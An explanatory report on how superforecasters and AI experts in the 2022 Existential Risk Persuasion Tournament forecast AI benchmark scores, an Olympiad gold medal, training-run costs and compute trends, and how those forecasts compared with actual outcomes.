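# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of AI capabilities, compute and timelines

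## How the tournament asked about AI, and who answered

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting study that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 169 people to estimate the risks to humanity up to 2100, including those from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions, many of them about nearer and more measurable things than catastrophe. On AI, FRI asked how well systems would score on standard tests, how much the largest training runs (the computation that produces a trained AI model) would cost, how cheap computing hardware would become, and when a machine with broad, human-like abilities would arrive.

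Of the participants, 89 were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate on short-run questions in earlier tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. The other 80 were experts in AI, biological risk, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament included both because each group has a distinctive claim to knowledge about humanity's future. Experts know the subject, while superforecasters have a measured record, though mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within about two years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, acknowledges that there is little evidence that this skill carries over to technical fields such as AI or to distant dates. Experts, however, may be more prone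 to groupthink. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that FRI wanted a reference set of probabilities from both groups so that people in policy debates could at least say where they disagreed with it.

The two groups disagreed about AI more than about anything else. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. This gap drew attention to their forecasts of AI capabilities. A forecast of what a training run will cost in 2024 can easily be checked decades before a forecast of extinction by 2100. Morris, writing with FRI, calls such short-run questions "early warning" indicators. They worked less well than FRI had hoped. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of them despite disagreeing sharply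 about the risk they were meant to foreshadow, and the results of those questions can't show which group is right.

### From individual forecasts to mixed teams

The tournament had four stages. In the first, participants forecast alone, and FRI encouraged them to write down their reasons. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI merged these into mixed teams for the third stage. In the fourth, each mixed team read another mixed team's work, and its members could revise their forecasts once more.

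According to Williams, another of FRI's co-authors, each team produced its own forecast and an accompanying wiki. The wiki gave the strongest argument for the team's median forecast, the reasons for any higher or lower forecasts the team found plausible, and the main points of disagreement and uncertainty. FRI calls these write-ups rationales. They are the main evidence for why forecasters answered as they did. Somebody on the team made each argument in a rationale, but the team as a whole may well have rejected it.

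Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had expected the discussion to bring the two sides closer. Some participants blamed the format in comments beneath FRI's announcement. One doubted that slow written threads suited such complicated subjects. Another recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original question was no longer fresh, and knowing a dozen teammates mostly as anonymous usernames. So, at least on the long-run AI questions, the final medians are best read as the separate views of two groups that had seen each other's arguments.

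### How an answer became a group median

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters gave a probability for each of several dates. For example, they estimated how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full breadth of human abilities. For quantities and dates, FRI asked forecasters for their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A forecaster's 5th percentile is the value they think the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, and their 50th is the value they think the truth is equally likely to fall above or below.

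FRI then took the median of each percentile across the group. Suppose five people forecast the cost of a future machine, in millions of dollars. The numbers below are invented and omit the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Forecaster | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 10 | 60 | 300 |
| E | 30 | 100 | 500 |
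| Group median | 10 | 30 | 60 |

The group median is 30, which is C's middle estimate. It would still be 30 if E had said 10,000 instead of 100. This resistance to extreme answers is the main advantage of medians.

The range from 10 to 60 is harder to interpret, because its lower end comes from D and its upper end from B, and nobody in the group gave that range. If all five forecasters count equally, the group sees at most a 67% chance that the cost will fall within it, although it looks like a 90% confidence interval. D puts the chance of a cost above 60 at 50%, E at more than that and B at 5%, so the average is at least 21%. A sees a 50% chance of a cost below 10, and B and D each see at least 5%, so the average is at least 12%. Taking the median at each end discards most of the disagreement between forecasters.

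FRI's posts are inconsistent on this point. Hadshar's post on AI timelines labels such ranges "90% confidence interval". In a footnote to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar warns that they are not directly comparable with the intervals of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The footnote is the better guide, because an outcome outside one of these ranges has surprised the typical member of the group, but several members may still have given it a reasonable chance.

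FRI's papers also report a different kind of interval, a bootstrapped confidence interval around the median, which shows how much the median depends on who happened to be in the sample. It is calculated by drawing many random resamples from the forecasters who answered and measuring how much the median changes. The interval can be very narrow even when every forecaster is deeply unsure.

Estimates of very small probabilities can depend on how the question is asked. When FRI surveyed members of the public, their estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower if the question asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity beneath the announcement, thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, since experts had mostly formed views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.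 That is plausible, but FRI had not tested it. The concern applies to forecasts of a percent or less, and hardly at all to estimates of a price or a test score.

### How FRI rewarded forecasters

FRI could reward accuracy on near-term questions once the outcomes were known, but it couldn't do this for distant ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

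For forecasts about years after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own answer and also predicted the answers of the other experts and the other superforecasters. Those whose predictions came closest to the two groups' actual forecasts scored higher. The idea is that if the others are careful and well informed, predicting their answers takes much the same effort as working out the truth.

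One objection to reciprocal scoring is that forecasters can score as well by sharing a mistake as by sharing an insight. The XPT results give this objection some force. Superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts, but Hadshar points out that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They may have known their friends' opinions, so their higher scores may not be a reason to trust them more on the long-run questions.

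Hadshar does cite evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to do well on short-range forecasts, and within each group, including the experts, the high scorers gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. Karger and colleagues likewise found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. This is weak evidence that they are wrong about AI, since people can misjudge others' opinions and still be right about the risk itself. It is not yet known whether reciprocal scores predict accuracy decades ahead, so for now they are a poor reason to prefer one group's forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

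FRI also gave prizes for good rationales. It hoped that people who wrote persuasively and predicted others' forecasts well would be those whose long-range forecasts deserve the most weight.

### The AI questions

The table lists the main questions on AI capabilities. Of the tests it includes, MATH consists of competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and QuALITY of comprehension questions about long passages. "Domain experts" are the XPT's AI experts, and "all experts" also includes experts from the other fields.

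| Subject | Resolution | Who answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | Short-run; already resolved | Superforecasters and domain experts |
| Year in which AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | On the event; resolved in July 2025 | Superforecasters and domain experts |
| Spending on compute in the largest AI experiment | End of 2024, 2030 and 2050 | 31–32 superforecasters; all experts |
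| Lowest price of one GFLOPS (a billion operations per second) on a widely used processor | End of 2024, 2030 and 2050 | 31–32 superforecasters; all experts |
| Gain in training efficiency on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, since the 2012 model AlexNet | End of 2024 and 2030 | 31–32 superforecasters; all experts |
| Date of the first "advanced AI", a single system that meets four listed criteria | On the event | 32–34 superforecasters; 23–24 experts, 9 of them domain experts |
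| Whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 27–32 superforecasters; 12–15 experts, 5 of them domain experts |

Some of the counts are ranges because not everyone who answered a question gave a forecast for every year or every percentile. FRI also asked about economic quantities that AI might affect, such as US spending on computer research and the labor force participation rate in rich countries. Those questions resolve in 2030 or later.

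The last column matters as much as the forecasts, because some groups were very small. FRI had 30 domain experts on the question of an AI catastrophe, but only nine on the date of advanced AI and five on the Bostrom question. With five people, the median is the third-highest answer, and one more participant could have shifted it noticeably. Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that FRI had too few domain experts on spending, hardware prices and training efficiency to analyse them separately, so it reported all experts together. About a third of the experts on the spending and efficiency questions came from fields other than AI or general existential risk, so an "expert" forecast of the cost of a training run is partly the forecast of people who work on climate, pandemics or nuclear weapons.

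The number of superforecasters also dropped, from 88 on the AI extinction question to about a third of that on most of the capability questions in the table. The superforecasters who put extinction at 0.38% overlap with those who forecast hardware prices, but the two groups are not identical.

### The participants

FRI's posts contradict each other on the head count. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI-risk questions. The number of experts in each field also adds up to 80: 32 in AI, 15 in existential risk generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.

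FRI recruited these experts by contacting research labs, university departments and organisations working on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. It then picked the applicants with the strongest backgrounds, so the experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so roughly 39 experts and 72 superforecasters finished. One commenter on the announcement suggested that joining a months-long tournament about the end of the world is odder for an expert than for a superforecaster, and that the experts who joined were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas. This is speculation, but like the meetup figures, it suggests that the XPT's AI experts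 may have expected more from AI than AI researchers in general did.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two outside reviews of the tournament paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the paper's versions that the language model Claude generated at The Unjournal's request, lists the reviewers' criticisms. Its contents are unverified, so it is a rough guide at best. The listed criticisms include the choice of experts, possible bias from dropouts, the risk that participants anchored on earlier forecasts that FRI showed them, and confidence intervals that failed to capture the uncertainty. The example of the five forecasters makes the criticism of the intervals easy to believe.

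Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so none of them reflect its release. FRI also ran an unpaid postmortem survey from November 2022 to February 2023, and some of those answers may reflect it.

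## Forecasts of benchmark scores and of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. The XPT covered three of them, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, as well as the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's strongest secondary-school mathematicians. AI did better on all four than either group had thought likely.

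### The three tests

MATH consists of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. A system has to produce each answer itself rather than choose from a list. An invented problem of roughly this kind is "How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 4?" (The answer is ten.) When MATH came out in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of it. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, quotes MATH's creators as finding that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale.

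The creators also tested some of the problems on computer science students, who scored between 40% and 90%. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Cotra's article, thought these scores made MATH look harder than it is. The students had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. Barnett also read through the dataset and found that many of the problems, perhaps most, needed only routine substitution into formulas.

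MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, many from practice exams. An economics question might be what to call two goods when a higher price for one increases demand for the other (substitutes). Random guessing scores about 25%. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 scored 44%, and Cotra gives 89.8% as the level of an expert in each subject. In QuALITY, the system answers multiple-choice questions about a long text, such as a short story. A typical question might be why a character changed their mind, which is hard to answer from any single paragraph.

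By the end of June 2022, shortly after the XPT began, the best scores were about 50% on MATH and 68% on MMLU. The best published MATH result had been about 7% until 29 June, when a paper on Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, reported 50%.

### What the groups expected for 2024

FRI asked participants to forecast the best scores in 2024 and 2030. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) examines the 2024 forecasts for MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt is a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose student Dan Hendrycks led the work on both benchmarks.

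In the tournament's first stage, the typical superforecaster gave only a 5% chance that any system would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. Minerva reached 50% at about the time of these forecasts. Steinhardt concludes that the superforecasters had failed to foresee Minerva and had poor intuitions about the benchmark, though some may have run out of time to update. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva before the deadline.

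By the final stage, around October 2022, the AI experts' median for MATH was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts a great deal, but these were still lower than the experts'. Steinhardt compared both groups with Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In August 2023, its median forecast for 2024 was 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. Metaculus users saw about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was therefore between 89% and 95%. On MMLU the chances were 50% and 30%, so the superforecasters' 95th percentile must have been close to 90% and the experts' a little higher.

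The best MATH score was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which closed at the start of 2025. This is at the top of the experts' range and probably above the superforecasters'. The figure depends on whether systems may use a calculator or write code. GPT-4 had already reached 84.3% with a code interpreter by August 2023, and commenters on Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether that should count. One objected that a short script can solve many contest problems by trying every possible answer, so the score would no longer measure problem-solving.

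QuALITY is a less clear case. FRI found that its best score was also higher than participants had anticipated. But on Eli Lifland's Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), which used the harder QuALITY questions, the crowd expected 80.6 by January 2025 and the result was 69.7. The two questions may have used different measures. A benchmark's record also rises only when somebody runs a new model on it and publishes the score, and Steinhardt notes that researchers sometimes don't do this even when they could easily improve the record.

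### The probabilities of what happened

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an accuracy report on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. For the four AI questions, the report gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
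| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The bottom row gives the simple mean of each group's four figures, which add up to 38.9 for the superforecasters and 98.5 for the experts.

Forecasters gave percentiles for the scores and not probabilities like these, so FRI had to derive the probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile for a test is 82% and their 95th is 92%, and the best score turns out to be 90%. That is eight tenths of the way from 82 to 92, so it falls about eight tenths of the way from the 75th percentile to the 95th, which is the 91st. The forecaster therefore gave a 9% chance to a score of 90% or more. (The chance of any one exact score is tiny, so the probabilities in the table only make sense as the chance of a result at least that good.)

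If a group's forecasts are well calibrated, results will fall above its median about as often as below it, and these probabilities will average about 50% over many independent questions. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is close to 50%, so the result hardly surprised them. Their other three probabilities are low, and all four of the superforecasters' are very low.

FRI reports that the experts gave the MATH result a 21.4% probability, which is higher than Steinhardt's numbers suggest. If the experts' 95th percentile was 95%, they should have given a score of at least 94.8% a probability of little more than 5%. FRI may have averaged the individual forecasters' probabilities, which gives a few optimists more influence than a median does. It may also have resolved the question at a lower score than Metaculus did. Either way, the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

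### The Olympiad

The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records as gold-medal standard. For this question forecasters gave percentiles for a year, so the probability is the chance they gave to a gold medal that early. The superforecasters' 2.3% is below the lowest percentile that FRI asked for, the 5th, so the precise figure depends on how FRI extended the curve. A forecaster whose 5th percentile was 2028, for example, could have given gold by 2025 any chance under 5%. Both groups' median years were, in any case, later than 2025.

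This result is also harder to dismiss than a benchmark score. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data, so a model can score well partly because it has seen the answers. Leakage is much less of a concern for the Olympiad because its organisers set new problems every year.

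By late 2026, AI had advanced well beyond school mathematics contests. Robert de Neufville noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that language models can now solve important open problems.

### Why the two groups tied overall

Across all 38 resolved short-run questions, FRI found almost identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts forecasting in their own fields, despite the experts' better results in the table above. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a bell curve, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

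Most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

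The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The two subjects had different experts, and two subjects are too few to establish a general rule. But it is possible that the AI experts did better because they were optimistic about their own field and, in that field, optimism happened to be right.

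Many of the other questions left little room for skill because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Anyone who expected little change would have scored well. FRI tested this with two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

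The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

Simple rules would not necessarily have done well on AI. A no-change forecast made after Minerva would have put the best MATH score in 2024 at 50%, far less accurate than the experts' forecast of 80%. Extending the trend would have been difficult too, because the best published score had stayed at 7% and then jumped by more than 40 points in a day, so a forecaster in 2022 could have fitted almost any trend line to the data.

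Individual accuracy also doesn't show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, the accuracy score combines all the topics, so someone who forecast AI very well and carbon capture very badly could have ended up in the middle. The correlations are therefore little evidence about whether the people who were right about AI progress also worried more about AI.

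### Are AI experts the better guides to AI?

On all four AI questions, the experts gave the outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The ratio was 2.3 on MATH, 3.5 on MMLU, 2.2 on QuALITY and 3.7 on the Olympiad. If the four questions were independent tests, the ratios could be multiplied together, and the result would be strong evidence in favour of the experts, at about 65 to 1.

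But the four questions are far from independent, because they all depend on how fast language models improved after 2022. A forecaster who underestimated that progress would have been wrong on all four. If the questions amount to a single test, the results favour the experts by only two or four to one. The right figure is between that and the figure that assumes independence, and probably nearer the low end.

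The AI experts were also a small, self-selected group, and some of the best-informed people may not have answered. One participant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

Steinhardt's comparison is another reason to doubt that expertise was what mattered. In 2023 he ranked Metaculus, which is open to anyone, and himself about equal at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, then the XPT's superforecasters, then the forecasters of Hypermind, a prediction platform. The ranking is partly circular, since the 2024 results weren't in yet and he judged the XPT groups against Metaculus's newer forecast. But Metaculus had also done well on the scores for June 2023, which were already known. This suggests that closely following AI results may matter as much as working in the field.

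The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups' forecasts were mostly too low. On three of the four questions, the experts in 2022 gave the actual outcome a chance of one in four or less.

### Underestimation before and after the tournament

Earlier forecasts had also been too low. In 2021 Steinhardt paid Hypermind's forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the results were 50.3% and 67.5%. According to Cotra, they had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their MATH forecast for 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt found startlingly high at the time, but AI nearly reached it three years early.

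Forecasters in the contest were badly wrong about language models, but their errors on its two tests of computer vision were much smaller. Video recognition improved slightly faster than they had expected, and classification of images altered to fool the system improved slightly more slowly.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts in July 2022 for the following June and published his reasoning. For MATH, he listed ways scores might rise, with a rough estimate for each: up to 25 points from better methods of choosing among a model's answers, about 5 from more training on mathematics, up to 10 from better prompts that get a model to reason step by step, and a few from larger or better-trained models. The actual score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had been slightly too optimistic. On MMLU, GPT-4's score of 86.4% was at the 66th percentile. Most of the improvements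 he listed happened, although he had expected only some of them to. He had also forgotten that new models would train on more data as well as being larger.

Hypermind's forecasters again predicted MMLU scores badly in 2023, even though they had seen the previous year's miss. Some XPT participants had seen it too, and one cited Steinhardt's contest during the tournament as a warning not to underestimate progress, but the XPT forecasts were still too low. In August 2023, Cotra predicted more surprises, partly because both XPT groups expected so little spending on training runs.

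Surveys of researchers show a similar pattern. In mid-2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. Cotra points out that the experts expected AI to take years to be able to write a high-school history essay, but that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months.

Later forecasts of benchmark scores were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey from the end of 2024 in which 421 people predicted how AI would do by the end of 2025. The median forecasts for five benchmarks were as follows.

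| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

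Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. That is a far better record than the XPT's, but the questions were easier in that they looked only a year ahead. The respondents were also unusual. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people in AI, half of whom expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030. Even they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

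More recent evidence suggests that the XPT's ordering of forecasters still holds. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd says his own forecasts were also too low.

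Collections of well-known public predictions seem to show the reverse. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the predictions it covers overestimated how far AI would advance by 2025, and four of the five settled predictions on AI Forecast Ledger failed, including one that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. But both collections consist of notable predictions, and people who expect something dramatic soon are more likely to make those. The XPT and the later survey put the same questions to all participants, including those who expected little to happen.

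## Forecasts of the cost, compute and efficiency of the largest training runs

Developers have improved AI systems largely by training them with more computation, or compute. The compute a developer can buy depends on its budget and hardware prices, and how much that compute achieves depends on the training method. If the budget doubles, hardware prices halve and a better method halves the compute needed for a given result, the developer can achieve what would have taken eight times as much compute with the old method. The XPT had a question on each of these factors.

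In its 2025 summary of results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported no outcomes for the three questions. The best available checks are estimates from other organisations, chiefly Epoch AI, which suggest that forecasters greatly underestimated spending.

### Spending on the largest run

FRI asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The question covers only the final training run, excluding salaries, data and smaller trial runs. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model of AI timelines Hadshar compares with the XPT forecasts, estimated that a whole project could cost two to ten times as much as its final run. The question also excludes companies' spending on data centres, which serve many models and users for years.

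The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and their median 5th and 95th percentiles were $10 million and $70 million. The median of all experts was $60 million. For 2030, Ajeya Cotra puts the two groups' medians at roughly $100 million to $180 million. A commenter on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives the superforecasters' median as $100 million and their 95th percentile as $250 million, so the experts' median was presumably near $180 million.

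Hadshar summarises the superforecasters' longer-run forecast as a doubling every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. This implies 3.1 doublings over 26 years, which would take $35 million to about $300 million in 2050. Hadshar's yearly growth figures give a 2050 range of about $50 million ($10 million growing at 6.4% a year) to about $1 billion ($70 million growing at 11% a year).

An average over 26 years can hide a change of pace, and this one does.

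| Period | Superforecasters' median at start and end | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024–2030 | $35 million to $100 million | 4.0 years | 19% |
| 2030–2050 | $100 million to $300 million | 12.6 years | 6% |
| 2024–2050 | $35 million to $300 million | 8.4 years | 9% |

The typical superforecaster therefore expected spending to nearly triple in six years and then triple again over the next twenty. The commenter who supplied the 2030 figures at first wrongly claimed that even the boldest superforecasters expected only $140 million by 2032, having started from $70 million and doubled it about every six years. After Josh Rosenberg of FRI pointed out the error, the commenter corrected the figure to $250 million in 2030 but still thought it much too low.

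### Why the forecasts were low

Many forecasters started from what a large training run cost in 2022 and applied a modest multiplier. Others followed Cotra, who had based her estimates on what companies could afford. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and might borrow several times that, so Cotra thought one of them could spend about $100 billion on a single run by 2040 if it expected a transformative AI system to result. For the very long term, Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, by comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

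The low forecasts relied largely on the belief that costs had stalled. Hadshar quotes one team who said that the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, although the trend of the 2010s implied at least $200 million by 2021. This belief was already out of date. Epoch estimated in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022 (its researcher Cottier gives $43 million). The question covered the largest run at any time up to the end of 2024, so on either estimate the superforecasters' median was already too low before forecasts closed in October 2022.

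Forecasters couldn't have looked this cost up, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, but they could have allowed for undisclosed training runs. Cotra had done so in 2020, guessing that the largest unreleased model had already cost two to eight times as much as the largest public one. In a comment on Cotra's article, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that FRI's full report instead lists secrecy as an argument for low forecasts. He objected that secrecy was irrelevant, since the question covered unpublished experiments and a panel of experts would settle it if no authoritative figure existed.

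Some forecasters expected a shortage of data to hold spending down. DeepMind's work on its language model Chinchilla had suggested that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team inferred that developers would build smaller models and use less compute, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. The conclusion about compute does not follow, because training compute grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, and a smaller model trained on more text can require just as much. One forecaster who expected text to run short doubted that the shortage would last, because developers could turn to video and other data.

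Several arguments were about money. Meta and Google were cutting costs in 2022, and one team thought that "the days of 'easy money' may be over". Another suggested that researchers had been building expensive models to show off and that companies would soon cut back. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) instead describes an investment boom set off by ChatGPT's success, with hundreds of billions of dollars a year now going into AI computing equipment. General cost-cutting in 2022 was a poor guide to AI spending because AI was the product companies were most afraid of missing.

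Forecasters also argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth of models, so that costs would level off or fall after 2030. That would follow if developers were aiming for a fixed level of capability, but they have used the savings to train more capable models. The forecasters could still be right about the years after 2030, but only if developers at some point stop wanting more compute.

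One team observed that if the steep trend of the 2010s continued, a training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the whole budget of even the biggest companies. This was a good reason to reject that trend, but it didn't justify expecting hardly any growth, since $200 billion is more than 5,000 times the superforecasters' median of $35 million.

Two of the arguments for low spending could still prove right for 2050. Developers might build AI from many separately trained parts, so total spending could rise while each run stayed small. Or they might keep every run to a few months, which would limit its cost unless they could use more and more chips at once.

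Some forecasters expected higher spending, arguing that rich companies were competing hard to develop AI and that developers would spend more as AI earned more. Events have supported both arguments. Others imagined a public project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Large Hadron Collider, or a race between the United States and China. Costs rose past the forecasts without any such public project. One forecaster gave extremely high figures for the distant future, reasoning that AI itself might cause explosive economic growth.

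### What the largest runs have cost

In its model of AI timelines, Epoch assumes that spending on the largest training runs grows by 34% to 91% a year. At those rates, the cost of the largest run would have grown from $50 million in August 2022 to roughly $100–230 million by the end of 2024. The low end of that range is well above the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 and equals their median for 2030. The experts' forecast of $60 million was closer, but still probably two to four times too low.

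Metaculus users forecast the same quantity in *Most expensive AI training run by year*, which resolved at $178 million for its first year, in the middle of the range that Epoch's growth rates suggest. Their median forecast of $128 million was also too low, but by much less than the XPT groups' forecasts. The Metaculus medians for the later years rise to $379 million, then $873 million, then about $1 billion.

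The XPT groups also expected spending to grow far more slowly than Epoch does. Superforecasters expected yearly growth of 6.4% to 11% up to 2050, and experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Neither range overlaps with Epoch's. Some difference is reasonable, because Epoch extrapolated from past trends over a shorter period and no company can increase its spending by 90% a year until 2050. But the XPT groups expected growth to slow almost immediately.

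Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. That money would pay for data centres that will also do other work, so it is not directly comparable to the cost of a $100 million training run. Still, nobody would need such data centres if the largest run of 2030 cost close to $100 million.

### Money already committed, and groupthink

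The commenter beneath Hadshar's assessment thought that forecasters should have known better even in 2022. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it in compute by the commenter's account. On that estimate, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the largest training run of 2030 was about half the compute Microsoft gave OpenAI in 2019. GPT-3 was then a great success, which many people took as proof that larger models were worth paying for.

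Another commenter replied that the forecasts came before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's much larger later investment and before any serious information about GPT-4, and called them "still low, but not ridiculous". This is a fair defence of the 2024 median but a weaker one of the 2030 range. OpenAI would not have put all of Microsoft's compute into one run, but a cost above $250 million in 2030 deserved more than a 5% chance, since it only required companies to keep increasing their spending, as they had for a decade. Hadshar, who had worked with FRI since November 2022 but was writing in a personal capacity, called the XPT forecasts for 2025 "much too conservative" and was inclined to ignore those for later growth.

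Discussion between participants seems to have made the experts' forecasts worse. Finnveden found in FRI's full report that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters moved up a little. Finnveden thought even the experts' first forecasts looked too low. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed Hadshar's comparison for FRI, took this as evidence of groupthink among superforecasters. From talking to them, Kokotajlo had the impression that they deferred to one another a lot, and thought this understandable in people who do well at forecasting tournaments.

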